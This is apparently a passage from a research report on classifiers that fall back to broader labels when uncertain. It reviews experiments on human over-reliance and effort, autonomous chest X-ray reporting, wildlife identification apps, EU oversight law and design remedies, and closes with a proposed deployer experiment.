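As critics of fallback expect, the fact-checkers worked less when the AI seemed sure. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a probability of 100% than when it gave 50%. The next table compares people who saw exact probabilities with people who knew only the overall share of true statements. The last column estimates the change in how often people's own information would have led them to the right answer without the AI.

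| AI's probability that the statement is true | Change in time per statement | Change in accuracy of people's own information |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | −4.4 seconds | −2.7 points |
| 25% to 75% | −1.0 seconds | +0.2 points |
| Above 75% | −7.0 seconds | −0.3 points |
| All statements | −3.7 seconds | −0.1 points |

People saved the most time where the AI was confident, and this did little harm except on statements the AI rated as probably false. Such statements were rare, so the average effect was close to zero. The estimates assume that time, web searches and the use of outside sources together measure how hard people worked, but someone can look at a page for a minute without thinking. Still, the result suggests that a measured drop in checking may do much less harm than its size implies.

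The three levels reduced people's effort as much as the exact probabilities did. In this experiment, a fixed rule neither made people careless nor kept them alert.

Reduced effort can do more harm in other tasks. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI assessments cut people's effort by nearly 40%, and overall accuracy was higher with the less precise AI. Critics of fallback worry about this pattern, in which a better system produces worse results. In Agarwal and colleagues' own experiment, accuracy rose with the AI's help even though effort fell, so the pattern isn't inevitable.

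### Lists that grow when the system is unsure

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with a system that gave broader answers only when it was unsure. The system answered with prediction sets, so its broader answers listed more candidates rather than naming a coarse category.

In the simplest method, engineers use labelled examples to find a probability cut-off that the true category reaches in, say, 95% of cases. The system then lists every category that reaches it. With a cut-off of 0.1, a clear photograph that gets 0.93 for "sandal" produces a list of one item, while a confusing photograph that gets 0.45 for "bottle", 0.30 for "candle" and 0.15 for "battery" produces a list of three. Cresswell and colleagues used a refined version that keeps the lists shorter.

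The researchers randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: naming the object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in an online comment, or saying what sort of thing a highlighted name referred to, such as a politician or a sports team. In each task, 50 people had no help, 50 always saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a list whose length varied with the model's uncertainty. The researchers made both kinds of list contain the right answer about equally often, and told people how often. After each decision, people learned the correct answer.

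In all three tasks, people with the varying lists were more accurate than people with the fixed lists. In the emotion task, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4%. The fixed lists clearly improved accuracy over no help in only two of the tasks. Neither kind of list consistently made people faster.

The varying lists were also shorter, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 items. Some of their advantage may therefore come from giving people fewer options to consider, rather than from showing how sure the model was. Cresswell and colleagues credit both but cannot separate their effects.

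Most of the benefit came when the variable-length list had only one item. For the same examples, people with fixed lists saw the model's best answer alongside two others, with nothing to show that the model was sure of it. People evidently made good use of a single answer from a system that sometimes gave several. This supports fallback, since a specific name from a classifier that sometimes answers "dog" could help users in the same way.

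How often the system gives a single answer also matters. Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with a less efficient method, whose lists averaged 2.77 items instead of 2.49. People's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. They did about as well as before on lists of a given length, but they saw fewer lists with only one item. A fallback classifier with a needlessly high threshold might lose much of its value in the same way.

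These experiments give some evidence about over-reliance. The next table compares the figure people saw for how often the lists contained the right answer with how often they chose an answer from the list.

| Task | Stated share of lists with the right answer | Answers chosen from fixed lists | Answers chosen from varying lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| Emotions | 92% | 94% | 92% |
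| Names | 98% | 99% | 99% |

People relied on the varying lists about as often as was warranted, and in two of the tasks they relied on them slightly less than on the fixed lists. This counts against the idea that broader answers in uncertain cases make people follow a system indiscriminately. But the figures are averages over lists of every length, so they don't show how often people accepted a single answer that was wrong. People can also choose answers outside the list as often as they should, but in the wrong cases.

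In the object task, people showed signs of relying on the lists too much. The model was poor at recognising some objects, including batteries, blankets and buckets, and on those objects people with varying lists tended to do worse than people with no help. On the emotion and name tasks, by contrast, people with lists did worse than the model's single best guess would have done, so they could have gained by following the model more. The researchers had not planned these comparisons and did not test them statistically.

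This experiment comes closer to fallback than the loan and fact-checking ones, but none of the three compares users' trust in a classifier that falls back with their trust in one that always guesses. Cresswell and colleagues had no group who saw only the model's best guess, and they measured accuracy and reliance but not trust. They describe an earlier study by Babbar and colleagues (2022) that did compare prediction sets with single guesses. But the researchers in that study picked the images by hand, partly to highlight cases in which the single guess was wrong, which makes single guesses look worse than they would in ordinary use.

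### How people use a list

The effect of a list depends on when people look at it. Hullman and colleagues describe an image-labelling study by Zhang and colleagues (2024) in which some participants chose a label first and then checked whether it was on the list, while others started with the list and considered only the labels on it. Clinicians whom Lu and colleagues interviewed in 2022 said they would use a list to rule out conditions that made a treatment risky, or to spot dangerous conditions that meant a patient should stay in hospital.

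A coarse label is less useful for these purposes. Someone who thinks a dog is a Labrador learns something if a list of two breeds leaves Labrador out. The label "dog" fits all 120 breeds, so it can't show that the user's guess is wrong, and the user may even take it as confirmation. A list that leaves out melanoma can also reassure a doctor, which the label "skin cancer" can't do because it includes melanoma.

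Like coarse labels, lists don't show which candidate is most likely. Hullman and colleagues also warn that people misread the percentage that comes with a list. This percentage is an average over all lists, but even some researchers have described such figures as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. Cresswell and colleagues add that the percentage may not hold for long lists, which users most need to judge.

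A fallback classifier's overall accuracy could mislead people in the same way. In the kennel example, only 90% of the breed names were right, so a user who applied the overall 94% to a breed name would trust that name too much.

Hullman and colleagues also point out that the best use of any uncertainty estimate depends on what else the user knows. A user with no other information can choose the best action from a calibrated probability alone. But a doctor who has examined the patient may do worse by trusting the probability over the examination. The loan experiment fits the first situation, and fact-checking is closer to the second because people could search the web.

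### Lists that include broader categories

The method in *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* combines lists with fallback, so an answer can contain both specific and coarse categories. Among answers that meet the accuracy target, it looks for the one with the lowest value of

number of entries + β × number of specific categories they cover

The designer chooses β, which sets the penalty for vagueness. Suppose a program that recognises food has narrowed a photograph down to an omelette, a ham sandwich or a tuna sandwich. It could list all three, which scores 3 + 3β. It could also answer "omelette or sandwich", which has two entries but also covers cheese sandwiches, and scores 2 + 4β. If both answers meet the accuracy target, the program gives the shorter one when β is below 1 and the more specific one when β is above 1.

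In a preliminary user study by the method's developers, such mixed answers matched people's preferences better than ordinary lists did. For a photograph of a black widow spider, everyone preferred the mixed version, which replaced several similar species with a broader group. This is evidence that people find broader categories convenient when the alternative is a long list, but not that they understand the answers better or make better decisions with them.

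A single coarse category can also be much less useful than a short list. *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity* (Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of bird's-foot trefoil, a yellow wildflower. The program had to choose among 1,000 plant species. When it could name only one category, it gave the root of the category tree, which covers all 1,000 species. When it could name up to three, it listed the trefoil, the wild tulip and the lesser celandine. The program had trouble telling these plants apart, although they belong to distant branches of the tree. Someone who knows what a tulip looks like could finish the identification from that list, but the root category would not help them.

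People may not prefer the form of answer that helps them most. At the end of the loan experiment, Dreyfuss and Hoong let the 149 specialists choose what help they wanted. Sixty-nine chose the full score, 45 a yes-or-no message and 35 no AI. Among those who had earned the most with one of the yes-or-no messages, only 31% chose such a message, while 50% chose the full score. Each specialist made only ten decisions in each condition, too few to show reliably what suited them, so some of the mismatch is probably chance. Even so, users whom a designer asks to choose between seeing "Labrador" and "dog" may not pick the one they would do better with.

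## Whether graceful failure spreads automation

Valmadre's other worry is that graceful failure "may enable more widespread use of automatic classification". This can do harm even if no user misjudges anything. Suppose a hospital manager sees that a program now makes 4 errors in 100 cases, down from 10, and extends it from one department to three. The manager is right about the program, and the staff may check its answers as carefully as ever, but patients can still suffer more errors in total because it handles more cases.

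### When wider use adds errors

In a hypothetical example, a plain classifier handles 1,000 cases and gets 10% wrong, making 100 errors. Fallback cuts the error rate to 4%, but the organisation then gives the program 3,000 cases, so it makes 120 errors. Because fallback divides the error rate by 2.5, total errors rise if the volume grows to more than 2.5 times its original size.

But if people handled the other 2,000 cases before, they made errors too. The table counts the errors in all 3,000 cases.

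| People's error rate on the 2,000 added cases | Plain classifier on 1,000, people on the rest | Fallback on 1,000, people on the rest | Fallback on all 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 110 | 50 | 120 |
| 1% | 120 | 60 | 120 |
| 2% | 140 | 80 | 120 |
| 4% | 180 | 120 | 120 |
| 10% | 300 | 240 | 120 |

Extending the program reduces errors only where people's error rate is above its 4%. If people get 10% wrong, extending it prevents far more errors than it causes. If they get 2% wrong, adopting fallback and extending the program together still cut the total from 140 to 120, so the manager can truthfully report an improvement. But adopting fallback without extending the program would have cut the total to 80.

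The calculation also assumes that the program is as accurate on the added cases as on the old ones. This is optimistic, because organisations tend to start where a classifier works best. If the program gets 8% of the added cases wrong, it makes 200 errors in all.

Sometimes nobody handled the added cases before. Wider use then produces 80 more errors than using fallback on the original 1,000 cases alone, but it also gives 1,920 true answers that nobody would otherwise have had. That is a good trade for someone sorting photographs, but it may be a bad one for a person who is wrongly flagged by a fraud detector and would otherwise never have been investigated.

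### Wildlife cameras and nature apps

Fallback has directly widened automatic species recognition by producing labels where there used to be none. At Wildlife Insights, it replaced many empty results with a broader group. iNaturalist had too few photographs of some species for its program to learn them, so in 2019 its engineers pooled those photographs by genus or family and trained the program to recognise that group. The program could then give at least a rough answer for organisms it had not covered before.

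It is harder to show that fallback attracts more users. *Emerging technologies in citizen science and potential for insect monitoring* reports that BirdNET, an app that identifies birds by their sound, had more than 1.1 million participants in 2020. eBird, which requires people to identify birds themselves, had 317,792. This suggests that automatic identification attracts people who lack the skill to identify birds, but they might have used an app that always guessed a species just as readily. For researchers, speed probably matters more than graceful failure. SpeciesNet can process about 30,000 images a day on an ordinary laptop, according to Birch and Morris.

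Todd Michael Anderson of Wake Forest University uses SpeciesNet on pictures from Snapshot Serengeti, a camera project in Tanzania. Volunteers labelled the early pictures but could not keep up, and Anderson is now analysing about 11 million in days. In Google's tests on other projects, SpeciesNet named a species 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names were right. If half of the 11 million pictures contain an animal and the same rates hold, it will name the species correctly in about 4.3 million pictures and wrongly in 250,000. It will not name a species in another 935,000.

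Since the volunteers had fallen behind, many of these pictures would realistically have gone unlabeled without the program. The wrong names matter little in a study of common animals, but they can be a serious problem in a study of rare ones. If one picture in 10,000 shows a certain rare antelope, and the program mistakes one in 1,000 of the others for it, about ten of every eleven pictures labeled as that antelope will show something else.

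iNaturalist originally used coarse answers to restrain people's use of its species guesses. A user named SummitMetroParks-NaturalResources complained in *Identification Tool Suggestions* (2017), a discussion thread, that the app was adding "the craziest species" to the user's projects. Scott Loarie, iNaturalist's co-director, replied that the top species suggestion was right for 57% of 50,000 test photographs. To discourage people from going straight to it, the app showed a broader recommendation above the list. It could offer one for 77% of photographs, and 93% of those were right. Loarie wanted that figure to be higher, since this was the answer the app encouraged people to choose.

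How often people accept such suggestions is a poor measure of how much they rely on them. iNaturalist puts an icon beside identifications that came from a suggestion, but its *How can I tell if someone selected a computer vision suggestion?* warns that some users already know the species and pick the suggestion to save typing. Loarie admitted to doing this.

Other users then confirm or correct the identification. Loarie (2024), in *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct*, evaluates records that have passed this check. The 95% estimate isn't directly comparable with SpeciesNet's 94.5%, because the photographs and species differ, but it shows that human review leaves errors too.

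### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

In medicine, abstaining on doubtful cases has helped a program handle others without human review. ChestLink, developed by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, examines chest X-rays and issues the final report itself when it is highly confident that an image shows nothing abnormal. It leaves every other image to a radiologist instead of giving a broader diagnosis.

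In 2022 the program received a European CE mark as a Class IIb medical device, the second-highest of the EU's four risk classes. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* describes it as the first approved imaging program to make diagnoses autonomously. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* gives differences in radiologists' judgements as one reason the program reports only on healthy patients. Sectra, a medical imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*.

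AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* reports on a study that compared ChestLink with the judgement of specialist radiologists. The program flagged 99.1% of abnormal X-rays for a radiologist. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones (28%), and those 120 were 7.8% of all the X-rays in the study.

These figures imply that the program cleared about 10 of roughly 1,100 abnormal X-rays and issued about 130 automatic reports in total, so about one automatic report in 13 was wrong. For a patient who receives an automatic all-clear, this error rate is more relevant than the 99.1% figure, and much less reassuring. The rate is so high because nearly three-quarters of the X-rays in the study were abnormal. If only 20% were abnormal and the program performed the same way, about one automatic report in 125 would be wrong. Judging the program fairly also requires knowing how serious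 the abnormalities it missed were, and how many of them radiologists would have missed in ordinary work.

A second test used 10,000 X-rays from primary care in Oulu, Finland. According to a press release from Oxipit (2022), the program missed no critical findings and had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%, meaning it cleared about 36% of normal X-rays.

ChestLink has probably spread automation less than its makers hoped. Fischer (2022), in *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink*, reports the company's claim that the program would automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting. The share depends on how many patients are healthy. In a UK evaluation reported in AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, clinicians judged 45% of X-rays normal (37,048 of 82,761). If the program cleared between 28% and 36% of those, it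 would automate 13% to 16% of the work. At the Finnish rate, it would automate less than 40% even if every patient were healthy.

So the program's caution made it plausible to remove the radiologist from some cases, much as Valmadre feared, but also kept those cases few. Agarwal and colleagues favour this division of labour for fact-checking, with software deciding the cases where its confidence is high. A hospital with a backlog will be under pressure to lower the confidence threshold so that the program can clear more images, and each reduction will look minor compared with the previous one.

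### Who deals with the remaining cases

A radiologist has to read any X-ray on which a program abstains, but when a program labels a picture "mammal", a person may or may not finish the identification. The Idaho Department of Fish and Game uses SpeciesNet for a first pass, and people then verify the results. At five seconds each, finishing the 935,000 incomplete answers for the Serengeti pictures would take about 1,300 hours. Developers elsewhere have started to build a second program that narrows such labels down to species, so fallback can create a new task for automation. A researcher who instead discards the broad labels will undercount the animals that are hard for the classifier to recognise.

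Automation may reduce people's work by a smaller percentage than it reduces their cases. Suppose a hospital takes 100 X-rays and software clears 16 of them as normal. If these obvious cases would take a radiologist one minute each and the others take three, the software removes 16% of the images but only 6% of the work. A manager who then cuts staff by 16% will leave each remaining radiologist with about 12% more work than before the software was introduced.

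Those radiologists will also see a different mix of images, with abnormal ones rising from 55% to about 65%. This may help them stay alert, since people miss rare targets more often than common ones. But the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder, because people lose practice and context. A trainee who rarely sees a plainly normal chest may find it harder to recognise a slightly abnormal one. How far this happens with X-ray software is uncertain, and the effect is probably small when the software removes only 8% to 16% of images.

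A more serious problem is that reviewers who see only the uncertain cases never see the confident errors, so neither they nor the engineers can correct those errors or learn from them. Wildlife Insights uses human-verified labels to train SpeciesNet. If its users verified only the broad labels, a species that SpeciesNet confidently misnamed could stay misnamed in every later version.

### What European law requires

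The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They don't include nature apps. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system, which the Act calls automation bias.

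As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties will cover a system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. ChestLink has been on the market since 2022, so it could remain exempt for years.

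Article 14 only partly addresses the problem of wider use. Keeping people aware of automation bias may achieve little, given the earlier evidence that instructions don't prevent it. The article sets requirements for each system's design but doesn't limit how many decisions an organisation gives that system, so an organisation could comply fully and still go from 100 errors to 120. An overseer also can't easily reverse an X-ray report that nobody reads. But the Act requires oversight to suit a system's risks and autonomy, which leaves room for other arrangements, such as checking a sample of reports.

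Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation already prohibits, with exceptions, decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the EU's highest court limited organisations' ability to avoid this prohibition by having a person make the final decision.

The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that people will repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. But the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on such a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision.

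The court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. The agency would not have to explain its scoring because it had made no decision, and the bank could not because it generally didn't have the information. Under the ruling, such scoring is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

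The ruling is about a probability, but its reasoning should extend to a coarse label such as "high risk" if lenders almost always act on it. The test is how strongly people rely on the output, regardless of its accuracy or level of detail. In the loan experiment, specialists followed a well-chosen yes-or-no message more closely than a full score. A lender that switched from full scores to such messages to improve its decisions would therefore also strengthen the case that the software, not the loan officer, was making them.

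## Ways to keep reliance in line with accuracy

The easiest way to keep users from misreading a coarse label is to include the uncertainty in it, so that they see "dog; breed uncertain" instead of "dog". The note has to mention the breed, because "low confidence" alone could make users doubt that the animal is a dog.

### Marking an answer as a fallback

Microsoft advises designers on fallback, meaning any switch to another method or to a person when an AI is too uncertain to act. If users would notice the switch, Microsoft suggests considering whether to tell them about it, particularly in high-stakes uses, early versions and products for expert users. Whether users would notice is a poor test for coarse labels, because the novices who most need to be told are the least likely to spot a fallback.

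Microsoft also lists five pitfalls. The fallback may come too late or fail to solve the original problem. If it is noticeable and frequent, it disrupts people's work. When the system hands over to a person, the signal may be unclear or late, and the person may not know how to take over or what to do afterwards. The words "breed uncertain" address only the unclear signal. In a clinic, the label should also give the next step, such as "skin cancer, type uncertain: order a biopsy". In the kennel example, the notice would appear on 40 of 100 photographs, often enough that people might stop reading it.

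Experiments with similar markers are not encouraging. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. A program recommended one and was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether it was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When it was only somewhat confident, these students rejected more of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice, took longer and reported a heavier workload. Overall, they did no better than students who saw no labels.

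Students used the program's advice more accurately and decided faster when they were shown how it had weighed the options. However, Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such detail also made people more willing to agree with the program. The nearest equivalent for a classifier is probably to name the breeds it couldn't tell apart, as in "dog; Labrador or golden retriever", so the user can compare them with the photograph.

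### Stating how often each kind of answer is wrong

A single accuracy figure for the whole program would overstate how reliable the kennel classifier's breed names are. An app could instead show a rate for each level of the hierarchy, such as "Labrador (1 in 10 breed names is wrong)". According to Gardony et al., people understand frequencies like "1 out of 10" better than percentages, especially if they are less comfortable with numbers.

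An experiment on finding naval mines shows how much a single accuracy figure can leave out. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had 70 people search sonar images with an aid that marked suspected mines. The aid had two settings and was right on 83% of the images in both. The last two rows of the table can be worked out from the first two.

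| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Mines missed on 50 images with one | 11 | 5 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 87% | 79% |
| Share of unmarked images that contain a mine | 20% | 12% |

The researchers told one group the false-alarm rate of each setting. This group was about equally ready to report a mine in both settings, while the other group reported mines more readily when the aid raised more alarms. Knowing the rate also made people trust the aid more, but it didn't make them better at telling mines from other objects. Even after some practice, the aid didn't improve accuracy. Participants were right on 84% of images without it and on 81% or 82% with it.

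How the figure is phrased may also matter. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had people classify tissue samples for an invented disease with the help of an AI that made systematic mistakes. People who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than people who read that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about AI errors also helped. Earlier work by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute cite, found no difference between the two phrasings, so the effect may depend on the task. In the third experiment, people who used the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone, even when they had been warned.

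In 2011, Heather Neyedli, Justin Hollands and Greg Jamieson tested four ways to display the reliability of a combat identification aid like the one that answers "unknown". The displays showed reliability as a pie chart or a random mesh, and either combined it with the target's identity or kept the two separate. People relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined reliability and identity. They also distinguished targets better with the mesh than with the pie chart, although in a second experiment with still scenes this held only when reliability was low. This suggests that a nature app should show its error rate in the label itself rather than on a help page.

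Printing these rates costs little, but keeping them true costs more, because someone has to label a fresh sample of photographs whenever conditions change.

### Confidence that fits what the user already knows

A more ambitious display shows the calibrated confidence of each answer. Even a perfectly calibrated figure can lead a sensible person to the wrong decision, because they also have their own opinion. For example, a classifier might be given only a photograph of a mole, while the doctor has also heard the patient's history.

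| Classifier's probability of melanoma | Doctor's own view | Patients | Share with melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | unsure | 80 | 30% |
| 40% | suspects melanoma | 20 | 80% |
| 60% | unsure | 20 | 40% |
| 60% | suspects melanoma | 80 | 65% |

The classifier is calibrated, since 40 of the first 100 patients have melanoma and 60 of the second 100 do. But among patients whose doctor suspects melanoma, the disease is more common when the classifier's figure is lower. If the photograph looks harmless, the doctor is probably relying on something not in it, such as a history of bleeding. If the photograph looks alarming, the doctor may be relying on the photograph alone, in which case the suspicion adds no information to the classifier's figure.

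If an operation is worthwhile only when the risk is above 70%, the doctor should operate only on the 20 patients with an 80% risk. But a sensible doctor who operates when the classifier's figure is 40% will also operate when it is 60% and their own suspicion is just as strong. The doctor will therefore operate on both groups or on neither, and both choices are wrong. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that such cases exist even when the classifier is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is a reliable guide to the truth.

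Their remedy is to calibrate the classifier separately for each level of the user's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. A doctor who suspected melanoma would then see 80% for the first group and 65% for the second, and could safely follow the higher figure. The doctor has to enter a view before seeing the program's answer, and the engineers need records of many earlier cases in which doctors did so.

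Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 judgements by 471 people on four tasks. In one task, recognising cities, the AI's confidence fitted people's own confidence almost perfectly, and people using the AI did better than the AI alone. In the other three, the fit was worse, and the AI alone did better than people using it. The tasks also differed in other ways, so these results only suggest that the fit made the difference.

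Their later experiment, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), kept the task the same. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's calibrated probability of red and could change their guess. The researchers chose which cards players saw to control how well the AI's probability fitted the players' own confidence. When players' first guess was wrong, they ended with the best available guess 15 or 16 percentage points more often in the two groups with a good fit than in the group with a poor fit. When their first guess was right, they did so 1 or 2 points less often in the groups with a good fit.

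A developer can't choose what users already know, so a fourth group provides a more useful comparison. These players saw cards chosen in the same way as in the poor-fit group, but the researchers corrected the AI's figures using data from 302 other players. The correction led players to make the best final guess about 2 percentage points more often, though the evidence was weak for one of the two kinds of round. That is a small improvement for so much data about users. A hierarchy would probably need even more data, because the theory and the game both cover only two outcomes and a kennel has dozens of breeds.

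### Prompts that depend on the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason had an AI give warnings when a participant's trust rose above 8 out of 10. They also tested the opposite approach, in which the AI gave reasons for its answer when trust fell below 5. The table covers decisions in which the participant's trust was below 5 and the participant at first disagreed with the AI.

| Prompt | Change in the mistake it targets | Change in accuracy |
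|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the answer, at low trust | 13% to 31% fewer rejections of right advice | up 10% to 19% |
| Reasons against the answer, at high trust | 10% to 23% fewer acceptances of wrong advice | up 8% to 20% |

The ranges cover both the laypeople and the doctors, with 20 to 30 people for each version of the AI. Making people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but showing "AI is thinking…" for ten seconds when trust was low did not help.

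Those tests used a simulated AI. In another test, which used a real language model, people with high trust accepted 42% of its wrong answers when it gave such prompts and 56% when it didn't. People with low trust rejected 44% of its right answers with the prompts and 65% without them.

These are some of the largest effects of any remedy, but they depend on knowing how much the user trusts the AI. The participants rated their trust after every problem, which few users of a nature app would tolerate. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of inferring trust from the interaction instead. The best correlated at about 0.5 with people's own ratings, and all five were poor at detecting very high or very low trust. Participants also learned the right answer after each problem, which foragers and doctors often don't.

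A classifier might work with a cruder trigger, such as the number of answers a user has accepted in a row without checking. After fifty breed names, the app could add "a golden retriever can look like this" to the next answer. But a long run of acceptances may also mean that the answers were right, and Srinivasan and Thomason point out that high trust may not be a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user.

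### Making people decide first

An older approach keeps people from accepting an answer before they have thought about the case. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared several such designs, known as cognitive forcing functions. They asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Depending on the forcing design, people decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, clicked a button to see it or waited 30 seconds for it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

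| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs made people much better at catching the AI's mistakes but hardly changed their overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, people's accuracy on the rest must have fallen, from about 72% to about 67% by a rough calculation from the table. People also rated the forcing designs as more complex. None of the three designs was clearly better than the others.

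Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant experiment on the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing may have made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a trade-off between better decisions and usability. In the meal experiment, though, decisions improved only where the AI was wrong, so forcing is best justified where missing an AI error does far more harm than rejecting a correct answer.

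Fallback is a mild forcing design, since a user who needs a breed and gets "dog" has to think about the photograph. But the over-trust objection concerns photographs on which the classifier is confident, and fallback doesn't make users think about those. A designer could choose one in twenty of them at random and hide the breed until the user had named one. This would take little of the user's time, and the answers would provide the records of users' own judgement that multicalibration needs.

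### A test that a deployer could run

None of these studies tested a classifier that gives a broader category when unsure, so an organisation that plans to use one should run its own experiment. It can assign users at random to three versions of the same model. All three name the same specific category when confidence passes the threshold. Below the threshold, the first still names a specific category, the second abstains, and the third gives a broader category.

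The organisation then plants errors among the confident answers. The best ones are real mistakes that the model made with high confidence on cases whose true category is known. They should be about as common as in ordinary use, because an unusual number would change how much people trust the classifier. In a clinic, the cases should be old ones, so that accepting an error can't affect a patient's care. Participants should agree beforehand to be tested, without learning which cases contain errors. They should get only as much feedback as they would at work, and they shouldn't have to give their own answer before seeing the classifier's.

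For each case, the organisation records whether the user checked the answer, how long they took and what they finally decided. Each group needs to make about 290 decisions on planted errors for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accepted errors from 20% to 30%. At the kennel's rates, a user sees ten planted errors in about 170 photographs, so 29 users per group would be enough if every decision were independent. But a user who is careless once is likely to be careless again, so 50 or 60 would be safer.

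The photographs should be spread over many sessions, because it takes time for trust to form and for the novelty of a new label to wear off. A final session without the classifier would also be useful, because in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, an earlier study by Vicente and Matute, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after it was removed.

| Result | Likely meaning | What to do |
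|---|---|---|
| All three groups accept about equally many planted errors | fallback doesn't make these users careless | choose the version with the best final decisions |
| The abstention and fallback groups both accept more than the guessing group | seeing fewer errors makes people less careful | add prompts or spot checks on confident answers |
| Only the fallback group accepts more | the coarse labels themselves raise trust too far | mark them as fallbacks and test again |
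| The fallback group accepts fewer | coarse labels remind people that the program has limits | keep the labels visible |
| Acceptance is equal, but the fallback group's final decisions are worse | people misuse the coarse answers | change the hierarchy or state the next step |
| The fallback group checks less but accepts no more errors | people have dropped checks that found nothing | leave it alone |

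Fallback can still be the better choice if it leads people to accept more errors, but this can depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that over 1,000 cases the fallback group accepts 12 confident errors and mishandles 5 coarse answers, while the guessing group accepts 8 confident errors and 15 wrong guesses. Fallback then leads to 17 mistakes and guessing to 23. But if each confident error does three times as much harm as any other mistake, the weighted totals are 41 for fallback and 39 for guessing, so guessing does slightly less harm. The organisation should therefore decide how to weight each kind of mistake before it sees the results.
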